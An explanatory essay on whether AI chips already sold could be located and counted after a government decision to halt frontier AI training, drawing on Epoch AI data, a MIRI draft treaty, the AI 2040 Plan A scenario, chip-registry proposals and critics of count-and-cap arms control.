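# Whether AI chips already sold can be found and counted after a decision to halt

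## What has been sold, who holds it, and what an inventory would record

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs (tensor processing units) and Trainium respectively. Companies have bought millions of AI chips since 2022, and no government appears to keep a full list of where they are.

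The missing list would become a practical problem if one state ordered, or several agreed on, a halt to training more capable AI systems. Training the most capable systems takes a great many AI chips working together, so a government trying to enforce a halt, or to check that another government was complying, would want to know who has the chips and where. It would need this information for the installed base, which is every AI chip already sold and not yet scrapped, whether running, in storage or in transit. A late count is an inventory of the installed base that begins only after the decision to halt.

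### From one chip to a cluster

Leading AI models are trained on many chips at once. Manufacturers mount several chips in a server (Nvidia's DGX H100 holds eight), and some newer designs fill a whole rack, a cabinet roughly as tall as a person. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 chips wired to work as one machine. Both Nvidia systems are among the most common configurations, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles much of the public data on AI hardware. Data-center operators then network many servers or racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one task.

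The largest AI computing site had about 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site of that size fills one or more large industrial buildings, but a single server fits in a van, and anyone counting chips has to account for both.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in strength that a plain tally of them says little about computing power. The usual remedy is a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak (8-bit is a compact number format that developers now use widely):

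H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. All H100-equivalents given here follow this convention.

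Converting to H100-equivalents can also make a count much smaller. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with reduced performance to satisfy American export rules. In the last quarter of 2024 it sold about 325,000 of them, by Epoch AI's estimate, and together they amounted to fewer than 49,000 H100-equivalents. If 100,000 chips went missing, the loss would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents for H20s but around 250,000 for Blackwells, Nvidia's later generation, going by Epoch's figures for a data center in Abilene, Texas. A late count would therefore have to record the model of each chip as well as the number of chips.

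The unit has known weaknesses because it is based on specifications, and chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability. But Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, the activity a halt would stop.

### How much there is

Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Much of the difference is probably one more quarter of sales, because the later piece gives roughly 16 million sold by the end of September.

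The same piece estimates that between 12 and 16 million of those 20 million were in operation at the end of the year, depending on whether the typical installation delay was two quarters or one. If that is right, between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power ever sold was in warehouses, server factories, transit or unfinished data centers, where a search confined to working data centers would have missed it.

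According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100-equivalents were added that year. At 2.5 times that rate, 2026 would add more than 30 million and bring the total above 50 million. This is a rough extrapolation that Epoch has not endorsed, but it suggests that most of the computing power to be found in a late count, in early 2027, would be less than about a year old. Recent sales records would help with the count, but the large share of chips still on their way to data centers would complicate it.

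### Who owns it

Ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure covers only official purchases, so it leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

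| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14 million | 71% |
| – of which Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, and several of the conversions between shares and amounts are rounded. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, and xAI is the AI developer that has since merged with SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures does not fully break down the remaining owners. These owners include at least dozens of smaller neoclouds, projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own,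 research laboratories, and firms such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025.

These figures are quite encouraging for a late count. A single government could send an order to five company headquarters and expect answers covering most of the world's AI computing power. The companies are large and publicly listed, keep internal records, and have a great deal to lose by lying.

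A chip and its owner may be in different countries, since American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. Epoch's ownership data do not show which country each chip is in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, does sort them by location, and puts about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The 15% does not contradict the 5% in the table, because the two figures come from different samples at different dates, and the 15% covers clusters by location while the 5% covers chips by owner.

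Knowing who owns a chip does not establish who is using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose training a halt would target, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. An inspector with a list of owners would still need Microsoft or Amazon to say which customers were using which machines.

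The remainder is also a large number of chips, even though its share is small. One percent of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the biggest AI data center in the world had in February 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million for all purposes at the end of 2025, and the "everyone else" row is nearly twice that. Those chips are scattered among many owners, which limits their use for a large training run until someone gathers and networks them. This row also has the thinnest records. Epoch can estimate the number of chips smuggled into China only within a wide range, and it assumes that they did not come out of the largest customers' purchases. On that assumption, some of the chips the table assigns to "everyone else" were already in China.

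### One chip, from factory to scrap

An Nvidia Blackwell chip made in 2025, for example, starts out at several suppliers. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the processor, other companies make the high-speed memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. (Google and Amazon also use other partners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components names Broadcom for Google's TPU, and Marvell and Alchip for Amazon's Trainium.) At this stage the manufacturer and Nvidia both know where the chip is. The chip may then sit in Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

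Next the chip goes to its first customer, often a server maker. Nvidia books the sale on that delivery, so the address in its accounts may be a factory that the chip will leave within weeks. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its revenue comes from hyperscalers, so it knows something about the final buyers, but that figure doesn't show where each chip went. The server maker learns where the finished server goes, unless it sells through a distributor, in which case the distributor learns it.

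After a server is delivered, the buyer may not switch it on right away. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said installation took weeks. In Epoch's model, CoreWeave nonetheless had about 79,000 chips waiting for electrical capacity at the end of the year. Once the server is running, the data center's operator knows which hall and rack it is in. A landlord who leases out the building knows the tenant and the power bill, but perhaps nothing about the chips. A company that rents the server over the internet may know only what region it is in. Governments get information at particular points, such as when an export needs a licence, and what they learn is usually the plan for the chip at that time.

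After a few years the owner may resell the chip privately, and the maker need not hear of it. Diversion means that a chip goes to a user or country other than the one approved or recorded at its original sale, and it can happen at resale or on the way to the first owner. Eventually someone scraps the chip, which leaves the least evidence of any stage. Even for CoreWeave, which publishes its chip counts, Epoch had to assume that about half of the company's 17,000 chips from 2022 went out of service during 2023. Epoch's world total makes no deduction for scrap. This hardly affects an estimate of computing power, since old chips are weak and few compared with new ones, but it matters to an inspector looking for particular chips. A dishonest owner can plausibly claim that a missing chip was thrown away.

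Somebody knows where a chip is at nearly every step, but no step requires anyone to know its history. A chip registry would provide that history by recording each chip's identity, owner and location and updating the record at every transfer.

### Three things an inventory could deliver

"Counting the chips" can mean producing a world total, a list of owners with the quantity each holds, or, most demanding, a record of every chip's serial number and verified location.

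Rough versions of the total and the owner list are already public, but a figure such as "20 million" makes them look more precise than they are. Epoch AI builds its estimates from company revenues, prices and disclosures. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers five chip designers, with data starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Revisions can also be large. In March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because it had begun to use volumes that Amazon had disclosed. Two months earlier, a change in assumptions about Google's product mix had raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only about 5%.

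Governments with legal powers could get a much more accurate total by reading the companies' own books. Even a perfect total, though, would not show who held the chips, and a perfect list of owners might not show which buildings the chips were in. No public source comes close to giving a verified location for each chip. Epoch's map of large AI data centers covers less than half of the estimated stock, and it lists sites rather than the serial numbers a registry would contain.

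### Correct and complete

A declaration is an owner's or a state's own statement of which chips it holds and where. It is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors use the same terms for states' accounts of their nuclear material.

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, with 600 in a data center in one city, 300 in a data center in a second city, and 100 in boxes in a warehouse. If it declares only the 600 and the 300, the declaration is accurate but incomplete. Inspectors could check every serial number at both data centers and find no error, because they would have no reason to visit the warehouse. To discover the undeclared 100, they would need a sales record showing 1,000 chips or a tip about the warehouse. If the company instead declares 600 chips in the first city and 400 in the second, the total matches the sales record, but inspectors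 would find the shortfall if they counted every chip in the second city. Checking a declaration therefore requires both site counts and outside evidence such as sales records. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because it requires some evidence that the declarer did not supply.

### The question

If governments ordered a halt before any chip registry existed, how much of the installed base could they locate and account for, how soon, and how sure could they be that nothing large was missing? They would have to rely on a late count. Examining how well that would work is not a recommendation to wait, since the likely results are one measure of what governments would lose by delaying a registry.

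Whether chips already sold can be found and counted depends on who is counting whose chips. A government counting chips on its own territory can compel companies to open their records and can send inspectors into their buildings, so its main obstacles are time, poor paperwork and owners it doesn't know about. Cooperating states must also reconcile their national declarations. A chip that left one country in March and reached another in May can appear in both lists or in neither, and each government has to decide how much of the others' work to accept without checking it.

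A state may also hide chips deliberately. Every entry in its declaration could be correct while the chips it left out run a covert project, meaning AI development on hardware hidden from the count. Other governments cannot order that state's companies to answer, and their inspectors may not be allowed in. They would have to rely on outside evidence of what its companies bought and what crossed its borders, overhead images of its buildings and power lines, and whatever their intelligence services can find out.

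## The case that most chips could be found after the decision

Two groups that want governments to halt or slow AI development have described in some detail how officials would find the chips, one in a draft treaty and the other in a year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040. Both expect governments to locate the great majority of existing chips but are less sure about finding those that a state tries to hide.

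### A treaty with a 120-day inventory

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of their proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing AI systems. Many chips would therefore keep running under supervision, and the supervisors would need to know where those chips were.

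Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though production is growing so fast that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, because a hidden cluster stays just as powerful when more chips are made elsewhere. They also doubt that a voluntary scheme would work, because some owners would refuse to take part, and the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

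Article V of the draft treaty gives each country 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate and inventory every set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about two ordinary Nvidia servers) and move it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the country must give an international technical body a register of these chips, which comes close to providing a verified location for every chip. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and networking, and their serial numbers where available.

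The country then has to update the register at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval. If all this worked, the late count would become a chip registry within about four months.

Several provisions deal with particular ways of cheating. A country may not break up a cluster to bring it under the threshold. International inspectors may accompany domestic officials, ask for records of who held the chips at each step of a transfer, and demand access to sites they find suspicious. Broken chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. This rule would stop owners from explaining away missing chips as scrap, but only for chips scrapped after the treaty took effect, because those scrapped earlier would have no certificates.

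The draft calls the process consolidation, but most of the computing power would not have to move. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. Scher and colleagues want the chips in a limited number of places because they think the security features of current chips are too weak for remote supervision. They see no other feasible option today except destroying the chips.

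### How findability falls with size

Scher and colleagues grade clusters by how hard they would be to find, and in an appendix they rate how useful each search method is for each cluster size. The table shows their grades alongside the methods they rate "very useful" to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard to find | Methods rated very useful at home |
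|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite and aerial images |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | The same |
| 1,000 | Unclear | The same, without the images |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Challenging | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

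These grades are expert judgments, not the results of a trial search. The grades for the largest sites are hard to dispute, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents takes up a lot of land and draws a lot of power, and the press or the owner has often reported it already. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000, and that locating the large ones would take days or weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives roughly the same lower limit for sites nobody is trying to conceal, but it does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

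Below that size, the search depends much more on legal powers. A government would first require every owner of a cluster above the threshold to report it. Officials would then collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with the reports.

If an owner could not explain a gap between the two, investigators could interview the people who build and equip data centers, including technicians, hardware vendors and the engineers who install cooling. Inspectors could visit any building mentioned in those interviews. Police could take over cases of suspected smuggling or concealment, and officers could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

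The draft also includes incentives. A government could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs into a monitored facility. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repaired them and used them in secret. These offers would probably appeal most to small owners, such as a start-up with a few servers and no strong reason to hide them.

In the MIRI ratings, sales records are "very useful" for clusters of 1,000 or more, but only "somewhat useful" at 100 and below. Finding the very small clusters would therefore take a lot of police work. The appendix allows two years to register the last of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V.

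Scher and colleagues nonetheless expect most of the chips to be found early, because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of them. They fitted a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up most of the total, to the cluster data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If chips are distributed this way, the authorities would register most of them quickly, even though most of the clusters would take much longer. The data focus on large clusters, so the fit is least reliable for small ones. But the hyperscalers' large share of the world's computing power also suggests a short list of sites would account for most of it.

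### A state that hides its own chips

All of this depends on a government actually trying to find the chips. Scher and colleagues call it a "significant challenge" to give other countries justified confidence that a state has no secret project using undeclared chips. They accept that consolidation may not be enough if a government undermines its own search, and would then rely on foreign intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites.

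Sales records could help expose even a secret government program. The program probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point, which would leave a gap between what the suppliers sold and what the state declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports this approach and recommends tracking chips instead of data centers. It finds that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, provided it already had the chips. If that is right, a state that wanted to hide a large amount of computing power would find it harder to get the chips without leaving a record than to hide them.

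I think this is the optimists' best argument, but it is weaker for chips that never had an accurate record. The MIRI draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had already been smuggled into China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has since estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

Scher and colleagues also assume that preparation begins before the 120 days. By the time the treaty takes effect, states would have started tracking chips, and the authorities would already be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. States would also have trained inspectors and prepared buildings to receive relocated chips. A government that had done none of this would need longer than 120 days, and the draft gives no estimate of how much longer. Scher and colleagues advise against waiting because they think that large secret state-run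 AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them as they realize how advanced AI could increase their power.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep training models, but in data centers that both governments can audit and under a limit on capabilities that the two raise together. The count of existing chips would have to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat.

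The best-known figure for that count is 98.5%, the share of existing chips that the AI Futures Project expects to track down. It comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author did some of the writing for the plan but speaks only for himself. The post describes finding existing chips as only slightly harder than controlling the supply of new ones, because most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

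The estimate comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects, which addresses the narrower question of how much computing power China could collect before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement considers a case in which China competently diverts chips starting one year before the deal, and the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It estimates that China could collect between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal, with 80% confidence. Subtracting the top of that range from 100% leaves 98.6%, which is probably where the blog's 98.5% comes from.

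So the percentage refers to the world's computing power, although all the hidden chips would be China's. Astral Codex Ten first applies the 98.5% to existing chips in general, but a few paragraphs later says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in audited sites. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total. In Plan A, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If China still had an eighth of them, it would have 25 million, and the possible sizes of a covert project would compare as follows.

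| Size of the hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Share of China's 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6% |
| Top of the 80% range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 11% |
| All of the missing 1.5% | 3 million | 1.5% | 12% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody knows what China's share will be in 2029. Its figures are probably too low, if anything, because ChinaTalk includes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud, and a covert project could not easily hide chips in somebody else's data center. Even so, the two readings of "98.5%" give very different results. If it applied to China's own chips, about 375,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, compared with more than seven times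 as many at the top of the supplement's range.

The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is a sixth of the computing power that the missing 1.5% would allow but still close to what xAI owned at the end of 2025. The median estimate when the plan came out was about 1.5 million, three times as large, and it does not account for the chance that the United States discovers the project after the deal begins. Kokotajlo's team thinks a project of 500,000 would very likely be discovered at some point, but is less sure of this than of its other conclusions about covert work.

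The supplement's range also covers less than the phrase "track down 98.5% of existing chips" suggests, because it only estimates how many chips China could hide on purpose. A count would miss chips outside any Chinese covert project too, such as those a bankrupt company sold without paperwork or those in a warehouse in a third country. The share of chips with a confirmed location could therefore be lower than 98.5% even if China hid nothing, and inspectors might have trouble telling these missing chips from hidden ones.

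I don't think the assumption that cheating starts one year ahead distorts the result very much, though it may seem to favor the optimists. If the world's stock grows from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029, it slightly more than doubles every year. More than half of the world's computing power would then be under a year old when the count began, so a state that started cheating a year ahead could try to divert chips from most of the stock. Competent American execution is a bigger assumption. It includes policies that the United States would have to adopt before the deal, so a government that turned to the problem only after ordering a halt could not count on the same range.

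The AI Futures Project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan. They remain substantially uncertain and have asked other researchers to improve the analysis. Their range is best read as the considered guess of a group that has modeled the problem, and no one has tested it against a real search.

### What both proposals rely on

Both proposals depend on a few owners holding most of the chips and on there being few manufacturers. The ownership figures support the first condition. On the second, Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. Officials could therefore learn fairly accurately how many chips exist and would know if a large number were missing, but it would be harder to find out where those chips went.

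The sales records are useful only if governments open them to inspection. Each government could probably force companies on its own territory to share their records, but the United States would also want to see Huawei's sales, and China would want to see Nvidia's. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it, which would protect some commercial secrets. Sampling would detect widespread false reporting more reliably than a single well-hidden purchase.

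Finally, both proposals also need time before the count starts. The MIRI researchers want states to use the months before the treaty for intelligence work. In Plan A, the monitoring equipment for audited data centers would take another one to two years to develop. Governments would also need time to negotiate, and a state that expected a deal could spend those months buying chips through intermediaries and hiding them. The Plan A estimate partly allows for this by assuming the cheater has a year's head start, but the 120-day deadline in the MIRI draft runs only from the date the treaty takes effect.

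## The case for recording chips beforehand, and the case that no count would suffice

The draft treaty and Plan A both assume that governments do a lot of work before the count begins. Some researchers want governments to start that work now by creating a permanent chip registry, whether or not a halt comes. Others doubt that better records would help much, either because they think the number of chips is the wrong thing to limit or because they don't expect rival states to agree on a limit.

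Not everyone who wants a registry opposes the optimists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon because delay will make it harder. All three work at MIRI, and Scher and Abecassis also wrote the treaty with the 120-day inventory. In one plan they examine, "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They accept that governments may have to start late, but warn that without significant effort now, a halt would be difficult even if governments wanted one.

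### Why a record is cheaper to keep than to rebuild

When a company sells a server, the seller and the buyer both have the serial numbers, the delivery address and the date in front of them. Sending those details to a registry is a small extra task. Two years later, an investigator might have to collect the same facts from a chip designer, a server maker, a distributor and a first owner, one of which has gone bankrupt and another of which is in a country that ignores the request. The losses multiply along the way. If investigators could reconstruct 95% of hand-overs, they could follow only about 81% of chips through four of them. (The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement.)

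If inspectors find a chip in a declared data center, it hardly matters how it got there. Defenders of late counts can therefore argue that an inventory needs a chip's present location and not its history. This is true for most of the installed base, which a few large companies own. But if sales records include 10,000 chips that nobody declares, investigators need the chain of owners to know whom to ask.

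A registry also changes how companies behave while chips are still being sold. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a "chain of custody", in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip is diverted. Every seller would then have a reason to check its customer and report the sale promptly. This is probably the best reason for starting early, because a late count cannot make sellers more careful about sales they have already made.

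*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of a chip registry as high and estimates that setting one up would take less than a year. But it says governments must start tracking existing chips well before they need the results, and it suggests closely following resales of H100s throughout 2025. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was still recommending that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, build a registry from chipmakers' customer data.

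### What the registry would contain

Belfield wants every state-of-the-art AI chip to have a unique identifier, either digital or physically added during production. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, from the factory to the chip's destruction.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar design based on export licensing. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, under a policy they call "compute security". A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record might be exempt from licensing if they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could introduce this system quickly because export agencies already run licensing systems.

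Put together, these proposals would give a chip the following record.

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry gains |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Chip producer | The chip's identifier and model |
| First sale | Seller | The new holder and any planned onward transfer |
| Installation | Owner or data-center operator | The owner and the location |
| Resale or relocation | Reseller or owner | The new owner, the new location, or both |
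| Scrapping | Owner, with an official check | Confirmation that the chip no longer works |

The proposals differ on who has to report. Belfield relies mainly on sellers, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners and data-center operators report what they hold. Using both would be safer, because each report could be checked against the other. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the check on scrapping, which the draft treaty also requires.

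Belfield thinks a minimal registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They are big enough to handle the paperwork, and together they make or own much of the world's AI computing power. But chips often pass through companies that are not on the list. If Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which then sells the finished server to a small cloud company, the registry would not record the second sale. Such a registry would be most complete for the hyperscalers' chips, which are also the easiest to find in a count made after a decision to halt.

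Someone would also have to check the entries. Belfield expects random audits to be enough, since a data center for a frontier training run needs so many chips that an auditor would not have to examine all of them. The arithmetic supports this. If a share *f* of the registered chips is not where the registry puts them, and auditors check *n* chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

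If 1% of the chips were missing, 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This assumes that auditors can enter any building and that owners can't move chips ahead of the checks. More importantly, auditors can only draw chips that are in the registry, so random checks can test whether its entries are correct but not whether it is complete.

### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

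*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives three reasons not to replace the registry with a search for undeclared data centers after a decision to halt. The first is distributed training, in which several distant sites work on one model. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each instead of putting them in one conspicuous place. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

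Most data centers also don't contain AI chips. When the work appeared in 2024, AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity. Inspectors who went from building to building would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks and that any state would be reluctant to open. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors who started there would have far fewer sites to check.

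Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, saying that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, which inspectors could then visit. If so, a late count could still find chips that the sales records missed, and the lack of a registry would matter less. But they are concerned with what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes a great power willing to spend billions of dollars on concealment, which is the harder case and the more relevant one for a halt between rivals.

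Hendrycks and colleagues don't favor a halt, and describe a voluntary moratorium as more of an aspiration than a workable plan. They want the United States to track its chips and encourage China to do the same, much as Washington wanted Russia to secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Each government would keep a registry of its chips for its own security, so it would have little reason to falsify the records. Once the two agreed to a halt, a government planning a covert project would have a reason to leave chips out. A registry that works well against smugglers may therefore be much less effective against cheating by the government that runs it.

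### The chips that came first

A registry that opened tomorrow could record new chips as they left the factory, but owners would have to enroll every chip sold earlier, and officials would have to check those entries against old sales records. A count after a halt would require the same work, but starting early avoids the 120-day deadline and gives honest owners less reason to fear that they will lose the use of chips they register.

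Rapid growth would raise the share of chips that a registry covers but would not reduce the number left out. Suppose a registry opened at the start of 2027, when the installed base may be about 50 million H100-equivalents, and recorded every new chip but no old ones. If the installed base reached 200 million by the start of 2029, as in Plan A, the registry would cover three-quarters of it. The other 50 million would still be more than twice the computing power the world had at the end of 2025.

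Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years or even months. This holds for a company that has to keep up with competitors, but if a halt worked, a covert project would have none, and better methods would let it do more with the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls about threefold a year. A halt might slow that trend, but age alone would not make unregistered chips harmless.

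The proposals also leave out some chips on purpose. Belfield's registry would belong to the United States and its allies, and he doubts that China would join the international agency he has in mind. IFP assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment will leave nearly all production to American chipmakers, so its registry would not record what Huawei makes in the meantime. Belfield also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found little diversion of chips, but that is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's later estimate that up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled.

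*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the optimists' reply. It accepts that tracking the millions of existing chips may be quite difficult at first, but says that strong political will, new laws and the small number of producers could help governments locate a significant fraction of them. A crisis might well create the political will that has been missing so far. However, "a significant fraction" is much less than Plan A's estimate of nearly all of them.

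### The objection to counting and capping

Cold War arms-control treaties limited the number of missiles or warheads and let each side check the other's total. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call this "count-and-cap" and say applying it to AI is a category error. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American defense think tank that published the paper, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

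The phrase is aimed at the AI policy statements that the American and Chinese governments issued in July 2025, not at any proposal for a chip inventory, but the argument behind it applies to both. A missile is a weapon whatever its owner intends. An AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". States compete, in Dodge and Hochberg's account, over hours of chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they say that none of these can be inspected or capped. (According to a closing note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these passages from a conversation with one of the authors, who then edited it.)

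They also expect one side to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not. They compare this with German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. Other governments knew about the German violations and did nothing, so better detection would not have helped. This is a serious problem for any inventory, because a government could learn that 200,000 chips are missing and still not act.

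The argument about phishing is weaker against a halt than against a ban on particular uses. Officials enforcing a halt on training would need to know whether anyone was training a more capable model, which takes many chips for weeks or months, rather than whether a model was writing a legal brief or a phishing email. Chip time is also easier to limit than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because it cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by the hours available. A group with 5,000 chips has at most about 44 million chip-hours a year.

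Critics who say no count would suffice are right that an inventory does not show what the chips are doing. An operator can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model without moving any chips. Supporters of verification accept this and propose first finding nearly all the chips, then confirming that they are doing something permitted. The tools for confirming how chips are used are immature. IFP reports that, even on some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and it says that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centers down. A complete shutdown would be much simpler to verify, since inspectors can check that a machine is off more easily than they can check its work, but it would also end the useful services that most halt proposals try to preserve.

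Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the whole range of AI inputs, including "the chips already in the wild". Governments can't withhold those chips without finding out where they are. Dodge and Hochberg complain that current enforcement is leaky, and cite the three men whom Singapore charged in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A registry would help with that problem. They object to using the information to enforce a treaty, and much less to collecting it.

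### The objection that nobody would agree

Dave Friedman accepts more of the technical case in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a reply to Plan A on his newsletter. He agrees that large data centers, advanced chip production and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development, but he doubts that being able to see the chips would produce an agreement about them.

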